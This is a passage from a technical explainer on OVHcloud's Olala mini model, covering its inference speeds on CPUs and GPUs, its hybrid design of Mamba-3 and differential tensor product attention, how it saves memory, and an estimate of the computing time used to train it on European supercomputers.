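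OVHcloud's figures also most likely measure only how fast the model writes an answer, not how fast it processes the prompt. The software can process a prompt's tokens together, so it reads each parameter once for many tokens, and speed is then limited by arithmetic rather than by reading parameters. In lu_zero's test, the server processed a prompt at 125 tokens per second, 17 times as fast as it wrote.

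A long prompt can still mean a long wait on a CPU. Processing Olala mini's full 32,000-token context window takes about 64 trillion operations for the active parameters alone. At an assumed 500 billion useful operations per second, the user would wait about two minutes for the first word of the answer. A graphics card performs tens of trillions of operations per second and would need only a few seconds. A CPU is fine for short questions, but a graphics card is a better choice for someone who wants to summarize fifty-page reports all day.

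### The 160 tokens per second on an RTX A4500

OVHcloud wrote that Olala mini runs on a GPU with 8 GB of memory and reaches 160 tokens per second on an RTX A4500. The A4500 has 20 GB, so the speed figure is not for an 8 GB card. All 13.6 GB of the model's BF16 parameters fit on the A4500 without quantisation. Inside IT called the card mid-range, but it is made for professional workstations and has more memory than most gaming cards.

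The speed is well within what the card can do. In BF16, generating 160 tokens per second requires reading 320 GB/s, half of the available bandwidth. At 8 bits it would take a quarter of the bandwidth, and at 4 bits an eighth. Small models often leave much of a GPU's bandwidth unused because the card starts a separate operation for each step of each layer, and the fixed time needed to start each operation adds up when the steps are short.

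OVHcloud may have measured the two claimed speeds with the model in different formats. Inside IT noted that the CPU reaches just under a third of the GPU's speed, but the A4500 has seven times the bandwidth of dual-channel DDR5-5600, so the gap should be wider if both used the same format. If OVHcloud used BF16 on the graphics card and the 6 GB file on a desktop CPU, the theoretical limits are 320 and 102 tokens per second, a ratio of 3.1, and each claimed speed is about half of its limit. This is only a guess, since a faster processor or less efficient GPU software would also narrow the gap.

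The GeForce RTX 4060, a popular 8 GB card, has a bandwidth of 272 GB/s, which would limit it to 308 tokens per second with the 6 GB file. At half that limit, it would generate about 150, almost as fast as the A4500. Keeping the experts in main memory would be slower. In BF16, the card would need 6.3 milliseconds per token to read the shared parameters and the CPU another 3.1 to read the chosen experts, which limits the speed to about 106 tokens per second before any delay in passing work between them. Either speed would be enough for a chatbot, which supports OVHcloud's claim about 8 GB cards, although its speed figure comes from a different kind of card.

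### Which software can run it?

For now, the main obstacle to running Olala mini on a desktop is software. llama.cpp needs specific code for each model design, and Olala mini's combination of Mamba-3 and differential attention is new. On 21 November, k33g_org reported that the official llama.cpp could not load the model, and neither could Ollama or LM Studio, two easier programs many people use to run models at home. OVHai LLM offers its own fork (modified copy) of llama.cpp, which users have to compile themselves.

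k33g_org set up the fork in an isolated Linux environment on a Mac. The environment had no access to the Mac's GPU, so everything ran on the CPU. A script compiled the program, downloaded the 6 GB file and started a local server that accepts requests in the same form as OpenAI's service, so that existing programs can use Olala mini in place of an online model. The first run took a few minutes, mostly for compiling and downloading, and later ones started right away.

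A developer can manage this, but it is difficult for an ordinary office worker. Users also depend on OVHai LLM to bring improvements and security fixes from the official program into its fork. The problem would disappear if the official project adopted the code, since programs built on llama.cpp could then add support as well.

It is unclear from the sources cited here whether two other programs that developers commonly use support Olala mini. Transformers is Hugging Face's Python library for experimenting with models and training them further, and vLLM serves many users from a GPU. The public Playground and Qwant's search engine must use some kind of server software, but OVHcloud does not name it in its announcement.

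k33g_org found that an answer on the CPU could take "quite a while" and recommended two settings. One displays the text as the model writes it, instead of all at once at the end. The other turns off reasoning, the steps the model can write out before its answer. Reasoning can be set to disabled, low, medium or high.

These complaints are consistent with OVHcloud's figure. Even at 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds, which feels long in front of a blank screen. Reasoning adds to the wait because, as point.free notes, the computer has to do the same work for each reasoning token, even if the user never sees the text. At the same speed, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would delay the start of the answer by 40 seconds. The CPU speed is therefore most useful for tasks that need short answers and little reasoning, such as sorting documents.

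### Why the saving shrinks with many users

A server normally handles many conversations at once. In each round it generates one token for every user and reads each parameter it needs only once, however many users need it. This is very efficient for a conventional model, because all users need the same parameters. In a mixture of experts, each user's token goes to its own selection of six experts, so the server has to read more experts as users join.

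If the router picked experts evenly and independently, the expected number in use per layer with *B* users would be 256 × (1 − (1 − 6/256)^*B*). In each round, the server would read those experts plus the 0.86 billion parameters that every token uses. The last column compares that amount of data with the 13.6 GB that a conventional model of the same total size would read.

| Users at once | Experts in use per layer | Data read per round in BF16 | Saving over a conventional model |
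|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.0 GB | 6.8 times |
| 8 | 44 | 3.8 GB | 3.6 times |
| 32 | 136 | 8.0 GB | 1.7 times |
| 128 | 244 | 13.0 GB | 1.04 times |

With 128 users, the server reads nearly the whole model in every round, so the saving in memory traffic almost disappears. In practice, the server would read somewhat less, because the router does not choose experts at random and similar requests tend to use some of the same ones.

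Even with many users, each token passes through only a billion parameters, against 6.8 billion in the conventional model. This still saves arithmetic, which eventually limits a busy server. Olala mini should therefore be cheaper to serve at scale than a conventional model of its total size, but not always by the full factor of 6.8. With 128 users, each expert handles only three tokens per round on average, and GPUs are inefficient at such small jobs. Load balancing also matters more on a server than on a desktop, because many tokens can go to one expert while others receive few.

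A desktop user can use the same effect through speculative decoding, which point.free recommends especially for CPUs. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one round, keeping the guesses before the first wrong one. With three guesses, as in point.free's settings, a round covers up to four tokens. By the formula above, Olala mini would then use about 23 experts per layer and read 2.8 GB in BF16 instead of 2.0 GB. If most of the guesses were right, the computer would produce three or four tokens per round while reading 40% more data than for one token.

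## How does Olala keep track of a long text?

Olala mini has two kinds of memory for earlier text. Seven of its 36 layers use attention, which keeps a record of every token. The other 29 are Mamba-3 layers, which use each new token to update a fixed-size summary. The layer counts come from k33g_org, who took them from the model card. OVHcloud names both techniques in its press release but doesn't explain them.

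The layers probably follow a regular pattern. Four Mamba-3 layers followed by one attention layer, repeated seven times, plus one extra Mamba-3 layer, would give the correct totals of 29 Mamba-3 layers and 7 attention layers, although other arrangements would too.

### Attention and the key-value cache

In the sentence "The contract that the two banks signed in March expires", the subject of "expires" is eight words back. Attention lets the model connect the two words directly. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that uses only attention to connect the words of a text. Many earlier translation models used recurrent layers, which pass a running summary from one word to the next. Mamba-3 is a modern version of recurrent layers, and Olala mini combines it with attention.

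For each token, an attention layer computes a key *k* and a value *v*, which play the same roles as in Gated DeltaNet, and a query *q*, which works like a search term. The layer then processes the current token in three steps:

1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own: *sⱼ* = *q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists. Dividing by √*d* keeps long lists from producing huge scores.
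2. It turns the scores into weights *aⱼ* that add up to one, using the same formula as for the router's weights. This function is called softmax.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights: Σⱼ *aⱼvⱼ*.

Scores of 2, 0 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so two thirds of the output comes from the first token. For a whole text, the formula is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The grid of weights is called the attention map. A layer normally computes several maps side by side, in units called heads, so one head can link verbs to subjects while another links pronouns to names.

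The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. A layer with 16 heads of size 128 stores 16 × 128 numbers for the keys and as many for the values, or 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, 36 such layers need 295 kilobytes for a single token and 9.4 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens. That is more than the 6 GB file that holds Olala mini's parameters.

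A large cache also slows the model down, because the processor must read all of it for each new token. On a desktop with dual-channel DDR5-5600 memory, reading an extra 9.4 GB per token would lower Olala mini's theoretical maximum speed in BF16 from 45 to about 8 tokens per second.

Long prompts also take much more computation. The layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text 32 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. Each head makes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 512 million for 32,000.

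### Differential attention

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, and in a long text the small weights add up. Suppose one earlier token is relevant and scores 8 points higher than every other token, which makes its weight about 2,981 times any other token's. It gets 75% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but less than 9% in a text of 32,000 tokens, where irrelevant tokens get the rest.

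*Differential Transformer* (2024) proposed a remedy. Each head computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys, and subtracts part of the second from the first:

(softmax(*Q*₁*K*₁ᵀ/√*d*) − λ softmax(*Q*₂*K*₂ᵀ/√*d*)) *V*

If both maps give similar weights to the irrelevant tokens, the subtraction removes most of that noise. Take a text of four tokens in which only the first matters, with λ at 0.6:

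| | Token 1 | Tokens 2, 3 and 4 (each) | Token 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Second map | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10% |
| First − 0.6 × second | 0.34 | 0.02 | 85% |

Training pushes the second map to capture noise because cleaner attention leads to better predictions, though nothing in the formula forces it to. The model also learns λ, which starts near 0.2 in the first layer and near 0.8 in deep layers. After the subtraction, the weights no longer add up to one, and some can be negative, so the layer rescales each head's output before passing it on.

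The method can work without enlarging the cache. The original design uses half as many heads, each with two keys of the usual size and one value of twice the usual size. Eight such heads store 8 × (2 × 128 + 256) = 4,096 numbers per token, the same as 16 ordinary heads. Dragon-3B probably followed this layout, since the software package Dragon LLM recommends for the model handles heads whose values differ in size from their queries and keys.

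According to *Differential Transformer*, a model with this kind of attention needs about 65% of the parameters, or 65% of the training tokens, to predict text as well as an ordinary Transformer. The gains in retrieval were larger. In one test, the experimenters hid six facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked for two of them. The ordinary model with three billion parameters answered 55% correctly and the differential one 85%. In another test, the passage with the answer received 3% to 9% of the ordinary model's attention, depending on where the passage was, and 27% to 40% of the differential model's. This supports the explanation that the subtraction removes noise.

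Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, but their accuracy often depends on the order of the examples, which should not matter. In another experiment, on four datasets, the differential model's accuracy varied less with the order. The models tested had three billion parameters and had been extended to texts of 64,000 tokens, twice Olala mini's current window.

### Tensor product attention

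Differential attention makes better use of the cache, and tensor product attention (TPA) makes it smaller. In a layer with 16 heads of size 128, each token's keys form a table with 16 rows and 128 columns. TPA, described in *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025), replaces that table with a few short lists from which the software can compute every entry.

Suppose a layer has two heads, each with a key of three numbers. The layer stores one weight per head, (1, 2), and one shared list, (3, 0, 1). Multiplying the shared list by each weight gives the key (3, 0, 1) for the first head and (6, 0, 2) for the second. In this example the layer stores five numbers instead of six, but at full size it stores 16 + 128 = 144 instead of 2,048.

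With a single pair of lists, all the heads have the same key apart from its scale. Designers therefore add up several pairs, and the number of pairs is the rank. At rank 2, the table of keys is

*K* = ½(*a*₁*b*₁ᵀ + *a*₂*b*₂ᵀ)

where each *a* has 16 numbers and each *b* has 128. The keys then take 2 × 144 = 288 numbers, and the values another 288 if they also have rank 2. The total is 576 instead of 4,096, or about seven times fewer.

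The computer can compare a head's query directly with *b*₁ and *b*₂, without rebuilding the keys, and then combine the two results using that head's weights. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as an ordinary comparison but reads far fewer numbers from memory. That is worthwhile on a desktop computer, where memory access usually limits speed.

The drawback is that all 16 keys for a token are now mixtures of the same two lists, whereas ordinary heads can store 16 unrelated keys. The method works if the heads would have stored much the same information anyway. In *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need*, models of up to 1.5 billion parameters using this method matched or beat models with ordinary attention and models that shrink the cache in other ways.

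TPA's sevenfold saving is less impressive than it sounds because one of those other methods, grouped-query attention, is already common. It has several heads share one set of keys and values. If 16 heads share four sets, the layer stores 2 × 4 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per token. TPA stores 576, which is 44% fewer.

### What "Differential-TPA" involves

OVHcloud's announcement does not define Differential-TPA, but the two methods combine naturally because TPA changes how the layer stores keys and values, while differential attention changes how it uses them. The combined layer would store short lists for each token, use them to compute two attention maps, subtract one map from the other, and apply the result to the values.

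The designers then have to decide whether the two maps share their stored lists. Eight differential heads have 16 keys, and one set of rank-2 lists can describe all 16. The values fit into a table of the same shape, so the cache stays at 576 numbers per token. If each map has its own lists and the layer factorises the double-width values separately, the total is 272 + 272 + 528 = 1,072 numbers per token, slightly more than in the grouped-query attention example.

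Sharing saves memory but could weaken the noise cancelling, because both maps would have to represent each token with the same two lists. The maps could still use different queries and mix the lists differently. Whether that is enough would have to be tested in experiments, and may depend on the rank.

### How Mamba-3 updates its summary

Like Gated DeltaNet, a Mamba-3 layer keeps a grid of fixed size, called the state, and updates it once for each token. Its predecessor, Mamba-2, has the simpler rule. For one column of the grid, *h*, and one input number, *x*, it is

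*hₜ* = *αₜhₜ*₋₁ + Δ*ₜBₜxₜ*

and the layer reads its output from the state as *yₜ* = *Cₜ*ᵀ*hₜ*. As in Gated DeltaNet, *α* fades the old state. *B* determines where in the state the new input goes, much as a key does in attention, and *C* determines what the layer reads out, like a query. Δ sets how strongly the layer writes, and a larger Δ also makes it forget faster.

The layer computes all of these from the current token, so it can learn to record important words strongly and barely record filler. If *α* stays at 0.9, a token's contribution falls to a tenth of its original size after about 22 more tokens. At 0.999, that takes about 2,300 tokens.

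This rule adds new content to the state regardless of what the state already holds, unlike the Gated DeltaNet layers in Dragon-3B. Old and new content under the same key therefore accumulates until the old content fades.

Mamba-2's designers simplified the rule to make training two to eight times faster than the first Mamba's, according to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post on the website of Tri Dao, one of the designers. Since then, running models has taken up a growing share of computing. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore made three changes in *Mamba-3* to get more out of each update.

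**A different discretisation rule.** The mathematics behind these layers describes a state that changes continuously, while text arrives one token at a time. Mamba-2 bridges the gap by treating the input as constant during each step. Mamba-3 takes a weighted average of the inputs at the start and end of the step:

*hₜ* = *αₜhₜ*₋₁ + (1 − *μₜ*)Δ*ₜαₜBₜ*₋₁*xₜ*₋₁ + *μₜ*Δ*ₜBₜxₜ*

When *μ* is 1, this is the same as Mamba-2's rule. When *μ* is 0.5, Δ is 1 and *α* is 0.9, the layer writes the previous token with a strength of 0.45 and the current one with 0.5. In theory, the average is a more accurate approximation only if *μ* stays close to 0.5. But Lahoti and colleagues got better results when they didn't constrain *μ*, so the benefit probably comes from writing neighbouring tokens together, which helps with short phrases and words that span several tokens.

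**Complex-valued states.** In Mamba-2, old content can only fade. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, so it can also rotate pairs of numbers in the state. For example, a layer can use rotation to track whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It can start with the pair (1, 0) and turn it by 180 degrees each time it reads a 1. After the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it has made three half-turns and holds (−1, 0), which means odd. Multiplying by a positive *α* can never flip the sign.

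When a graphics card runs a Mamba layer to generate text, it spends most of the time moving the layer's state in and out of memory. An ordinary Mamba update performs about 2.5 operations per byte moved, while an Nvidia H100, the card Lahoti and colleagues used, can perform about 295. The multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) version of Mamba writes several inputs to the state in each update and reads several outputs from it. With four of each, the layer does about four times as much arithmetic on a state of the same size. OVHcloud's announcement does not mention whether Olala mini uses this version.

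### How much better is Mamba-3?

Lahoti and colleagues trained each design at four sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The table has their results for models with 1.5 billion parameters. Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is the average over seven common tests. The last column is the time an H100 took to update the state once with 128 texts in parallel.

| Design | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Time per update (ms) |
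|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8 | 0.257 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 | 0.203 |
| Mamba-3, single input | 10.35 | 56.4 | 0.156 |
| Mamba-3, four inputs (MIMO) | 10.24 | 57.6 | 0.179 |

The single-input version led Gated DeltaNet by 0.6 points, a gap small enough that a different training run might have changed it. It also led at the other three sizes, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. The MIMO version's lead is more convincing, growing from 0.3 points at the smallest size to 1.8 at the largest. Its main drawback is in training, where its updates take about twice as long.

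A separate experiment with smaller models suggests that much of the improvement came from a less prominent change, the learned constants that Mamba-3 adds to *B* and *C*. Without these constants or the new discretisation rule, perplexity was 16.68. Adding the rule lowered it to 16.49, and adding the constants as well lowered it to 15.72. The experiment did not test the constants without the rule, so they may help less on their own.

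The rotations greatly improved performance on the tasks they were designed for. On the odd-or-even task, Mamba-3 scored 100 and Mamba-2 scored 0.9, on a scale where guessing gets about 0. On arithmetic with brackets, Mamba-3 scored 87.75 and Mamba-2 scored 0.88. Mamba-2 scored 47.81 on arithmetic without brackets, although Lahoti and colleagues describe Mamba-2 as no better than guessing.

A variant of Gated DeltaNet that can also flip signs scored 100 on the odd-or-even task and 93.5 on arithmetic with brackets, slightly better than Mamba-3. Mamba-3's scores on these tasks therefore don't show that Olala mini gained anything by moving away from Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-3's advantage over that variant is in speed and in ordinary language tests.

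Lahoti and colleagues also timed Mamba-3 against a Transformer of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Each model processed a prompt and then wrote a text of the same length. They took almost the same time at 512 tokens, but at 16,384 tokens the Transformer took seven times as long as single-input Mamba-3, because its cache grew with the text while Mamba-3's state stayed the same size. The Transformer was still faster at processing the prompt, even at the greatest length, so Mamba-3's advantage is in writing long answers.

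### Why mix the two kinds of layer?

Like Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-3 is weak at exact recall. If a contract contains 200 invoice numbers and a question is about one of them, the Mamba-3 layer must already have stored that number when the question arrives, whereas attention can look it up in the earlier text.

Lahoti and colleagues measured the difference with their 1.5-billion-parameter models. They also trained hybrids with one attention layer for every five Mamba layers, close to Olala mini's ratio of about one to four. In the first six tests below, the model must find information in real documents or questions, and it sees at most about 2,000 tokens. In the last two, it must find a short piece of information hidden in a longer text. All scores are percentages.

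| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3 only | Hybrid with Mamba-2 | Hybrid with Mamba-3 | Hybrid with Mamba-3 and extra normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| FDA | 58.4 | 23.4 | 71.0 | 65.9 | 52.4 |
| SQuAD | 46.6 | 40.1 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 47.3 |
| TriviaQA | 67.5 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| Natural Questions | 31.7 | 26.5 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| DROP | 26.4 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
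| **Average of the six** | **46.6** | **35.1** | **50.4** | **49.4** | **47.6** |
| Hidden information, 2,048 tokens | 100.0 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hidden information, 4,096 tokens | 0.0 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 96.0 |

Mamba-3 alone does worst when it has to copy a particular fact from a document. On the two extraction tests, SWDE and FDA, it averages 26%, against 54% for the Transformer. The gap on the other four tests is only about three points. Adding a few attention layers to Mamba-3 raises its extraction average to 62%, and this hybrid ties with the Transformer on the other four tests.

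Dragon-3B's much higher scores on SWDE and FDA are not comparable with these, because Dragon-3B is twice as large, was trained on 35 times as much data, and may have been evaluated on a different version of the tests.

When attention layers handle recall, Mamba-3 loses its advantage over Mamba-2 at this length, and the Mamba-2 hybrid averages a point more on the six tests. Mamba-3 is better on texts longer than those in training, but only with an added normalisation step that rescales the layer's output. That step raises the score for finding hidden information at 4,096 tokens from 9.4% to 96%, but lowers the FDA score by 13.5 points.

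Lahoti and colleagues trained all the models on texts of 2,048 tokens, and the Transformer encodes each token's position in a way that often fails beyond the length used in training. Its score of zero at 4,096 tokens therefore doesn't mean that attention cannot handle long texts. The attention layers in the hybrids have no such encoding, and developers of ordinary Transformers solve the problem by training further on longer texts.

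Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, also tested the combination at a size closer to Olala mini's. It compared a hybrid with seven billion parameters against Olmo 3, its conventional model of that size. According to the technical report, *Olmo Hybrid*, the hybrid did better on standard evaluations after both pre-training and a later training stage. Ai2 argues that recurrent layers efficiently track information that changes through a text. The report concludes that mixing the layers makes a model learn better from its training data, in addition to saving memory.

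Hybrids are no longer unusual. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among the open-weight models that use the approach. Olala mini stands out more for the particular components it combines than for being a hybrid.

### How much memory does Olala mini save?

The two savings multiply. Olala mini has attention in only 7 of its 36 layers, which makes the cache 5.1 times smaller, and rank-2 TPA would make it another 7.1 times smaller. The table assumes 16 heads of size 128 and two bytes per number. OVHcloud did not announce Olala mini's head sizes or ranks, so the figures illustrate the design's effect and are not measurements.

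| Design | Cache per token | At 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in all 36 layers | 295 KB | 9.4 GB | 37.7 GB |
| TPA in all 36 layers | 41 KB | 1.3 GB | 5.3 GB |
| Ordinary attention in 7 layers | 57 KB | 1.8 GB | 7.3 GB |
| TPA in 7 layers | 8 KB | 0.26 GB | 1.0 GB |

The Mamba-3 layers add very little memory. If they have the usual proportions for a model of this width, each one stores about 390,000 numbers, so all 29 take about 23 MB at two bytes per number. Each layer's fixed state is as large as the cache an ordinary attention layer would need for 96 tokens. For shorter texts, the state is larger than the cache would be.

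An estimate for a similar model supports the arithmetic. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced a series of small hybrids on 30 November 2026. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), Ai2 estimates that it uses 1.55 GiB of memory at 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.50 GiB if every layer used attention. One layer in five uses attention, so the cache should take a fifth of 7.50 GiB, or 1.50 GiB. The fixed states would account for most of the remaining 0.05 GiB.

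Olala mini's smallest file leaves 2 GB free on an 8 GB graphics card. With ordinary attention in seven layers, the cache for a 32,000-token text would fill nearly all of that. With TPA, even 128,000 tokens would need only about half of it. But if the two attention maps keep separate lists, the cache at 128,000 tokens would be about 1.9 GB, which again is nearly all of the free memory.

The saving also keeps the model fast as a text grows. On the DDR5 desktop, the theoretical limit in BF16 starts at 45 tokens per second. A full window of 32,000 tokens would lower it to about 40 with TPA in seven layers, or to 8 with ordinary attention in every layer.

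### Tests of the parts and of the combination

The evidence for each ingredient comes from models that differ from Olala mini in important ways. *Differential Transformer* and *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* tested models with attention in every layer. Lahoti and colleagues tested Mamba-3 with ordinary attention, in models trained on only 100 billion tokens and on no text longer than about 2,000 tokens. Dragon LLM's published results for Dragon-3B do not isolate the effect of differential attention.

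None of the sources cited here compares the combination of Differential-TPA and Mamba-3 with a simpler hybrid trained on the same data, and their separate benefits may not add up. Olala mini relies on seven attention layers for exact recall, and TPA limits how much each of them can store about a token. This could harm recall more than it would in a Transformer, where other attention layers can make up for the loss. But cancelling noise may be especially valuable with so few attention layers.

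Such effects are hard to predict. Lahoti and colleagues had removed the normalisation step from their pure Mamba-3 models as unnecessary, then found that hybrids needed it for texts longer than those used in training. They call the behaviour of hybrids "complex and oftentimes unintuitive".

A useful experiment would be to train two small versions of Olala mini, one with Differential-TPA and one with grouped-query attention and a cache of the same size, and compare how well they find facts in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Version 1.1 will need a similar test at 128,000 tokens. Memory should not prevent the longer window, but a model can process a text of that length and still fail to find a sentence in the middle of it.

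## How was Olala trained, and what did public computing time pay for?

Pre-training Olala mini probably used less than a tenth of the €7 million in public computing time that OVHcloud credits for the model. The rest must have gone to other work or gone unused. This estimate is rough because OVHcloud's announcement does not give the number of training tokens.

### The three supercomputers

A supercomputer is a large group of computers, called nodes, that are connected by a very fast network and work on one problem together. OVHcloud mentioned the supercomputers Jupiter, MeluXina and Jean Zay. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint undertaking for supercomputers, helped pay for Jupiter and MeluXina. Jean Zay is a French national machine that the public company GENCI bought.

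| | Jupiter | MeluXina | Jean Zay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Jülich, Germany | Bissen, Luxembourg | Orsay, France |
| Operator | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | LuxProvide, a state-backed company | IDRIS, a centre of the research agency CNRS |
| Funding | Half EuroHPC, half German federal and state governments | EuroHPC and Luxembourg | French state |
| Nvidia chip | GH200 | A100 | H100 |
| Number of those chips | about 24,000 | about 800 | about 1,450 |

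OVHcloud listed the chips and the machines in the same order, so the table pairs them that way. Jean Zay also has some A100s, so MeluXina may not have supplied all the A100s used.

Jupiter is by far the largest. According to a presentation on the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna's website, it has 6,000 nodes with four GH200 chips each. A GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, which can perform about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for the older A100.

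Training needs far more memory than running the finished model. The software commonly keeps 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for the change it has just calculated, and twelve for a more exact copy and two running averages that steady the changes. For 6.8 billion parameters that comes to 109 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB. Developers therefore usually spread the experts over a group of GPUs and run many such groups side by side. A training step then works like this:

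1. Each group receives different text and runs the model over it.
2. Within the group, the GPUs send each token to whichever of them hold its chosen experts, and send the results back.
3. Each group calculates how every parameter should change.
4. The groups average their calculations over the network and all make the same change, so their copies of the model stay identical.

The GPUs do no useful arithmetic while they wait for data from each other. A mixture of experts makes them wait more often, because of the traffic in step 2.

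### How a small company got the time

Dragon LLM had about 15 employees in November 2025, according to DirectIndustry's *Dragon LLM* (2025). Its first large grant of computing time came from the Large AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission launched in November 2023, according to the website of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, reported 94 proposals and four winners: Lingua Custodia (Dragon LLM's name at the time), Textgain from Belgium, Tilde from Latvia and Unbabel from Portugal.

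Each winner received €250,000 and two million GPU-hours to use within 12 months on LUMI or the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, EuroCC reported. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Even at an assumed €1.50 per GPU-hour for those machines' older chips, the computing time was worth €3 million, or 12 times the cash. In return, the winners had to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings, according to ANSA (2024).

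This prize cannot have covered all of Olala mini's training, because it was for two supercomputers other than Jupiter and its 12 months ended in June 2025, before Jupiter was inaugurated that September. Dragon LLM must have received an extension or separate grants. DirectIndustry reported that the Commission gave the company early access to Jupiter, and the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* lists the prize and the access to Leonardo and Jupiter as separate kinds of support. OVHcloud did not say in its announcement which scheme supplied the time on each machine.

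One regular way to get public computing time is to apply to EuroHPC, whose awards can be very large. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes a grant of 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo over two months, for a language model focused on Italian and other European languages. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes a grant of 600,000 node-hours over three months, for a model with 27 billion parameters. At four GPUs per node, the two grants equal 1.2 million and 2.4 million GPU-hours.

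Smaller companies can start with an AI Factory, a supercomputing centre that offers firms computing time and technical help. The firm behind the website ABTdomain received 5,000 GPU-hours on Leonardo over three months under the entry-level "Playground" scheme, according to its *DKSplit on EuroHPC* (2026). That is enough to test software on several nodes, but far too little to pre-train a model like Olala mini. Debeugny told Monde Numérique that the AI Factories already give small firms access to substantial resources, which he called a considerable advance.

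France allots time on Jean Zay through GENCI. In its review of 2025, GENCI counted 1,693 AI projects on its machines, and the users included start-ups and industrial companies. It put the saturation of Jean Zay at a factor of five, which appears to mean that applicants requested five times the computing time available.

OVHai LLM may find it harder to get free computing time in future. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise counts a parent company's staff and revenue, so the team stopped qualifying as one when OVHcloud bought it. The team could still join a larger project. In June 2026 a consortium called Europa won a later EU competition with a plan for a 400-billion-parameter model, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

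### What is known about the training

Besides the token count, OVHcloud's announcement leaves out the sources and languages of the training data, the stages of training, and which machine did what. The promised technical report would normally contain these details. Other sources fill in a few of them.

Pre-training most likely ran on Jupiter, since Olala mini is probably the model that Klaba mentioned to Marchandon in June. The best guide to the amount of text is Dragon LLM's plan to train its next models on more than ten trillion tokens. By November 2025, Debeugny had already told DirectIndustry about a model with seven billion parameters, one billion of them active. Ten trillion tokens is therefore a reasonable assumption for Olala mini, though the team may have changed its plan.

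Dragon LLM described Dragon-3B's training text only as large, general-purpose collections. According to the presentation on Regione Emilia-Romagna's website, the company's project on Leonardo and Jupiter was for European languages, so Olala mini's data probably includes a lot of non-English text.

Olala mini's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, exactly the size used in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so the team very probably reused Qwen's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The team could still have trained the model from scratch, because a tokenizer contains none of the model's parameters. But the text used to build a tokenizer determines which words it keeps whole, and Qwen's was not designed around French. If it splits French words into more pieces, the model will be slower in French and fit less French text into its context window.

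The French company LINAGORA took the other route with its Luciole models. It built a tokenizer with 128,000 tokens from text that was 20% French, according to a model description hosted by Featherless AI. LINAGORA also published more about its data. The *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base* lists the training text by type, including 9.2% program code, 3.5% English mathematics, 1.7% translated text pairs and 0.4% regional languages such as Breton and Occitan. EU law may require OVHcloud to publish a summary of Olala's data too, depending partly on how much computation the training took.

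**Later stages.** Olala mini has adjustable reasoning, so its instruction training must have included worked-out solutions. OVHcloud also calls it "agentic", so it should be able to use software tools. Developers usually train this skill by giving the model a task and tools such as a search engine. The model writes a request to a tool, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps that led to a correct result more likely. It is unclear how much of this training Olala mini received.

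The team had five months, between Klaba's June interview and the launch, to complete these stages and produce the specialised variants. They may have used Jean Zay or MeluXina, where small jobs are easier to justify than on Jupiter, but that is a guess.

### How much computing did Olala mini need?

A simple rule gives the approximate number of operations in pre-training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

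Running the model over a token takes two operations per active parameter. The software then works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, because at each layer it must calculate the effect of both the parameters and the layer's input. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. In Olala mini, which has seven attention layers, these would add less than a tenth to the total at a typical training length of 4,096 tokens.

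With one billion active parameters and ten trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²² operations. A conventional model with 6.8 billion parameters would need 6.8 times as many.

An H100 in a well-tuned training run performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum. At that rate, pre-training takes 1.5 × 10⁸ seconds of GPU time, or about 42,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed €2.50 an hour, this costs €104,000.

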